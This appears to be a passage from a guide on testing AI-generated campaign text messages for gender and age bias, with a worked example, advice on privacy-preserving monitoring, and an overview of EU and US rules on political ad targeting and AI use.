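Suppose a campaign wants a model to write a new text message for each recipient over 65, with the recipient's gender in the prompt. The campaign generates 400 messages for women and 400 for men, and has people check 200 of them for accuracy. The limits here are illustrative and the results are invented. Each gap is the men's figure minus the women's, with the 95% interval in brackets.

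| Measure | Limit | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty, from −1 to 1 | Gap within 0.10 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) | No |
| Commands per message | Gap within 0.25 | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.03) | Yes |
| Pairs where a judge model finds the man's message more forceful | 40% to 60% | 56% (51% to 61%) | No |
| Refusals and off-stance messages | Gap within 3 percentage points | −0.5 (−2.0 to 1.0) | Yes |
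| Messages with an unsupported claim | At most 2% | 0 of 200 (up to 1.5%) | Yes |

The campaign should not release this version. The true certainty gap could still be below 0.10, but the campaign can't keep generating messages until the result happens to pass. If the true gap is 0.12, a larger test would only confirm the failure.

The campaign has no reason to state the gender, so the simplest fix is to delete the label. If the campaign had a good reason to keep it, it could have specified which claims use "will" and which use "could", then tested again with new messages and the same limits.

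The campaign also wants a version for people aged 25 to 64, because only pensioners can apply for a heating grant. It lists the grant as an expected difference and runs a second test comparing the two age groups. The certainty gap is 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08), and the other measures also pass. As planned, only the messages to older readers mention the grant. The campaign can now release the product, with the versions in fixed rotation and a date set for the first check of live messages.

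### Retesting after a change

A passing result applies only to the combination of model, prompt and topic tested. In Islam's study, the gender gap in formality for climate messages written by Qwen fell from 0.071 to 0.007 after standard preference training. For vaccination messages written by Gemma, the gap rose from 0.091 to 0.140 after the same kind of training. Chance may explain some of the difference, but a developer can't assume that an improvement for one model and topic will carry over to another.

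The campaign should repeat the full test when it changes the model, rewrites the system prompt or adds a theme. After smaller edits, it can run a fixed set of prompts to check whether the results have changed. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the campaign should use a dated version if one is available and otherwise run the fixed set regularly.

### Monitoring with little sensitive data

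If the prompt names the audience, a campaign can monitor live messages without a database of recipients' identities. Each week, it can take a sample of live prompts, remove any personal details, and generate a second version of each message for the other group. The campaign doesn't send this version to anyone, but scores it against the one it sent. This gives a matched pair without any information about a real person.

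For comparisons of messages actually sent, the system can score each text as it goes out and store only running totals for each group: the number of messages n, the sum of the scores Σx, and the sum of their squares Σx². These are enough to calculate the average, Σx/n, and the variance:

(Σx² − (Σx)²/n) / (n − 1).

The campaign needs the individual texts only for a small sample that people will read.

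It is harder to monitor a chatbot that doesn't know its users' groups. Guessing them from names or writing style would create new sensitive data, often wrongly. Instead, the company can ask volunteers and blur their answers, a technique known as randomised response. Each volunteer's device reports the true gender with a probability of 75% and the opposite with a probability of 25%. No single report reveals much, but if the two groups are the same size, the measured gap is

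(0.75 − 0.25) × true gap = 0.5 × true gap.

The company doubles the result to estimate the true gap. This also doubles the standard error, so the company needs about four times as many volunteers for the same precision.

Frequent checks cause false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a weekly check of one measure would raise two or three false alarms a year even if there were no real gap. Setting the alarm at three standard errors would reduce that to about one in seven years. With 100 messages per group each week, the gap would then have to reach 0.17 to set off the alarm, so a weekly check would catch only large failures. Combining four weeks of data lowers the threshold to about 0.085, so the campaign should run both weekly and four-week checks.

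EU law treats age and gender as ordinary personal data but gives extra protection to special categories, which include ethnicity, health, religion and political opinions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows providers and deployers of any AI system to use special-category data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force.

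The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic data, must be insufficient for the purpose. The organisation must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The European Union's text does not require organisations to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category. A test of tone can use invented audience labels, so it would rarely justify collecting recipients' ethnicity. Collecting it is easier to justify for an audit of who actually saw an ad.

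### Records, notices and opt-outs

For each message, the campaign should be able to find the model version, the full prompt, the stated reason for any demographic label, and the text as sent. Otherwise, it can't investigate a complaint from a woman who says a message talked down to her.

A notice should tell readers more than that the sender used AI. It could read: "We used AI to write this message for people over 65. See the other versions here." The link matters most because it lets readers compare the versions. Participants at the EDPB event recommended explaining what the AI did, such as ranking users or predicting their engagement, and distinguishing the sponsor's decisions from the platform's. They also suggested a short first notice that leads to more detail, and advised against vague wording such as "may".

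Recipients should be able to opt out of the tailoring as well as the messages. If someone opts out of the tailoring, the system should stop passing their attributes to the model and send them the general version. The campaign has to test that version too, or people who opt out might get a more forceful text than everybody else.

### EU law in December 2026

EU law mainly restricts the data that advertisers use to choose recipients, and it prohibits the most harmful forms of manipulation. No EU rule requires messages to women and men to be equally forceful.

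The European Union's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers messages from political actors and any other message that is "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behaviour or legislation. An installer's advertisement for solar panels would probably count as commercial. But in Islam's audit, one of Mistral's messages to older men ended with "Call your reps". A similar message in an EU campaign for a climate law could well count as political.

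For online political ads, an organisation may use personal data for targeting or delivery only under three conditions:

- it collected the data from the person concerned
- that person gave explicit consent to their use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- it does not use special categories for profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal traits

An organization may not target political advertising at anyone it knows with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age. Anyone who refuses consent must get an equivalent way to use the service without political advertising.

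With consent, a campaign may still send different texts to women and men, and the regulation explicitly doesn't govern the content of political ads. A party's newsletter to its own members or subscribers is exempt only if the party doesn't use personal data to select who gets which message, so a party that sent separate versions to women and men would probably lose the exemption.

Organisations that target ads must publish a policy on how they do it and keep it for seven years after they last use the technique. They must also keep records, publish the results of a yearly risk assessment, and tell recipients which groups they targeted, why, and whether AI helped to target or deliver the ad. Data protection authorities can fine organisations that break the targeting rules up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

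Parts of this system are unfinished. At the EDPB event, participants said it was still unclear what counts as political advertising and when personalisation becomes prohibited profiling. The board was then in the early stages of drafting guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the Commission adopted technical rules in April 2026 for a public archive of online political ads and is working to set it up. The archive would help researchers compare versions of an ad aimed at different audiences.

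The Digital Services Act applies to commercial ads too, but only on online platforms. The DSA Observatory's *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?* quotes Article 26(3), which prohibits ads based on profiling with special categories of data. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban all ads based on profiling, but this did not pass. Article 28(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also prohibits platforms from showing profiling-based ads to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Neither article stops a platform from using an adult's age or gender, and neither covers a text message sent directly to a phone.

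The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but does not list gender. According to Holla's *The AI Act explained*, the second ban applies only when behaviour is significantly impaired in a way that could cause substantial harm, so a slightly more certain tone would not be enough.

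According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission interprets these bans as still allowing "lawful persuasion", and considers personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative". Deceptive personalised offers aimed at older people are an example of illegal exploitation. A message that falsely told pensioners their heating would stop unless they bought solar panels that week might qualify, but the references to fishing trips and grandkids clearly would not.

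*Prohibited AI Practices* says the bans apply to both the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported about six months later that none had announced any action.

Providers of some political AI systems will face a stronger duty to check for bias. The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk if people are directly exposed to their output. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for bias. Orrick reports that the Omnibus postponed the obligations for this class of systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

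### US law and company policies

The United States has no comparable federal law on targeting political ads, and constitutional protection of speech would make one difficult to pass. The strictest rules concern particular products. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing ads that indicate a preference based on traits such as race, religion or sex, and employment laws place similar limits on job ads, which also cover age. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair commercial practices, so false claims about savings from solar panels would be illegal whichever group received them. Many states regulate AI in election ads, but mainly fake images, audio and video of candidates. A truthful clean-energy text that is merely gentler towards women would probably break none of these rules.

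AI company policies would rule out some tailored election messages that US law allows. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic relaxed its rules on political content in September 2025 but kept a ban on voter and campaign targeting. However, a provider may not notice a campaign that describes its audience in neutral terms.

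Advertising platforms restrict whom advertisers can target more than what they can write. Since 2020, Google has limited the targeting of US election ads mainly to age, gender, postal code and the context in which the ad appears. Meta doesn't let US advertisers target housing, job or credit ads by age or gender. A political campaign on Google could therefore still aim one clean-energy message at women over 65 and another at men over 65, the audiences in Islam's example.
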